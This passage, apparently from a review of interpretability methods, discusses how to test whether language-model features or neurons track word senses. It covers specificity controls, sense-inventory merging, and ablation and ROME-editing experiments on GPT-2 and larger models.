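In the invented test, the feature failed on 40 of 100 "different" pairs. Suppose a broader inventory merges the two senses in 20 of these pairs, which removes them from the "different" set. If 16 of the 20 were failures, 24 failures remain in 80 pairs, and specificity rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Removing 20 pairs at random would remove about eight failures and leave specificity at about 0.60. If merging senses raises specificity well above the random result, this suggests that fine sense distinctions account for part of the low score. If it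 doesn't, the feature is failing on broad distinctions too, and label disagreement is less likely to explain those failures.

This method can mask the model's own errors. For "negotiation text", for example, Glite's grouping hides a clear difference between people and models. It is therefore best to regrade only the items annotators disagree on, or to report the unanimous items separately.

Philippov and colleagues applied the random-grouping control to lexicographers' and models' answers, not to activations. Their grouping is public for every candidate sense in lexEN, so other researchers could apply the same control to a probe. Using the control on PS-Eval would require an inventory other than WordNet's supersenses, because WiC already excludes pairs of senses that share a supersense.

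### Changing the feature and watching the output

Researchers can also disable a feature and see whether the model's predictions change for one sense only. For "bank", Ait Hou and Hwa used words such as "loan" and "account" to detect the financial sense, and "river" and "shore" to detect the riverside sense. If disabling a feature named for the financial sense affects only the financial predictions, the feature does what its name implies, and a low score on labelled sentences is a reason to check the sentence labels. If the predictions for both senses change equally, the feature's name is probably wrong.

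Ait Hou and Hwa did this with neurons rather than SAE features. GPT-2's predictions favoured the right sense 73% of the time. Disabling sense-selective neurons lowered that figure by eight percentage points, while disabling sense-blind ones lowered it by less than one. They also used ROME, a method for editing a model's weights, to change the prediction for one sense of a word while changing the other as little as possible. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised their selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The improvement was small but statistically significant.

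The perplexity results described earlier look mixed when compared with the effect of disabling random neurons. Perplexity rose by 2.62 for one sense, far more than any change from disabling random neurons. For the other sense it rose by 0.55, which is smaller than the fall of 0.64 that disabling random neurons produced on the same sentences. The difference between sense-selective neurons and other neurons was also smaller in larger models. Disabling sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as disabling other neurons in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

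Disabling a feature may have no effect even if the feature is related to the sense, because other parts of the model may carry the same information. This test also requires words that are likely to follow one sense and not the other. Such words are easy to find for "bank", but it's hard to think of any that would separate two senses of "say", "express in words" and "utter aloud". Interventions are therefore least useful for the close senses on which annotators disagree most.
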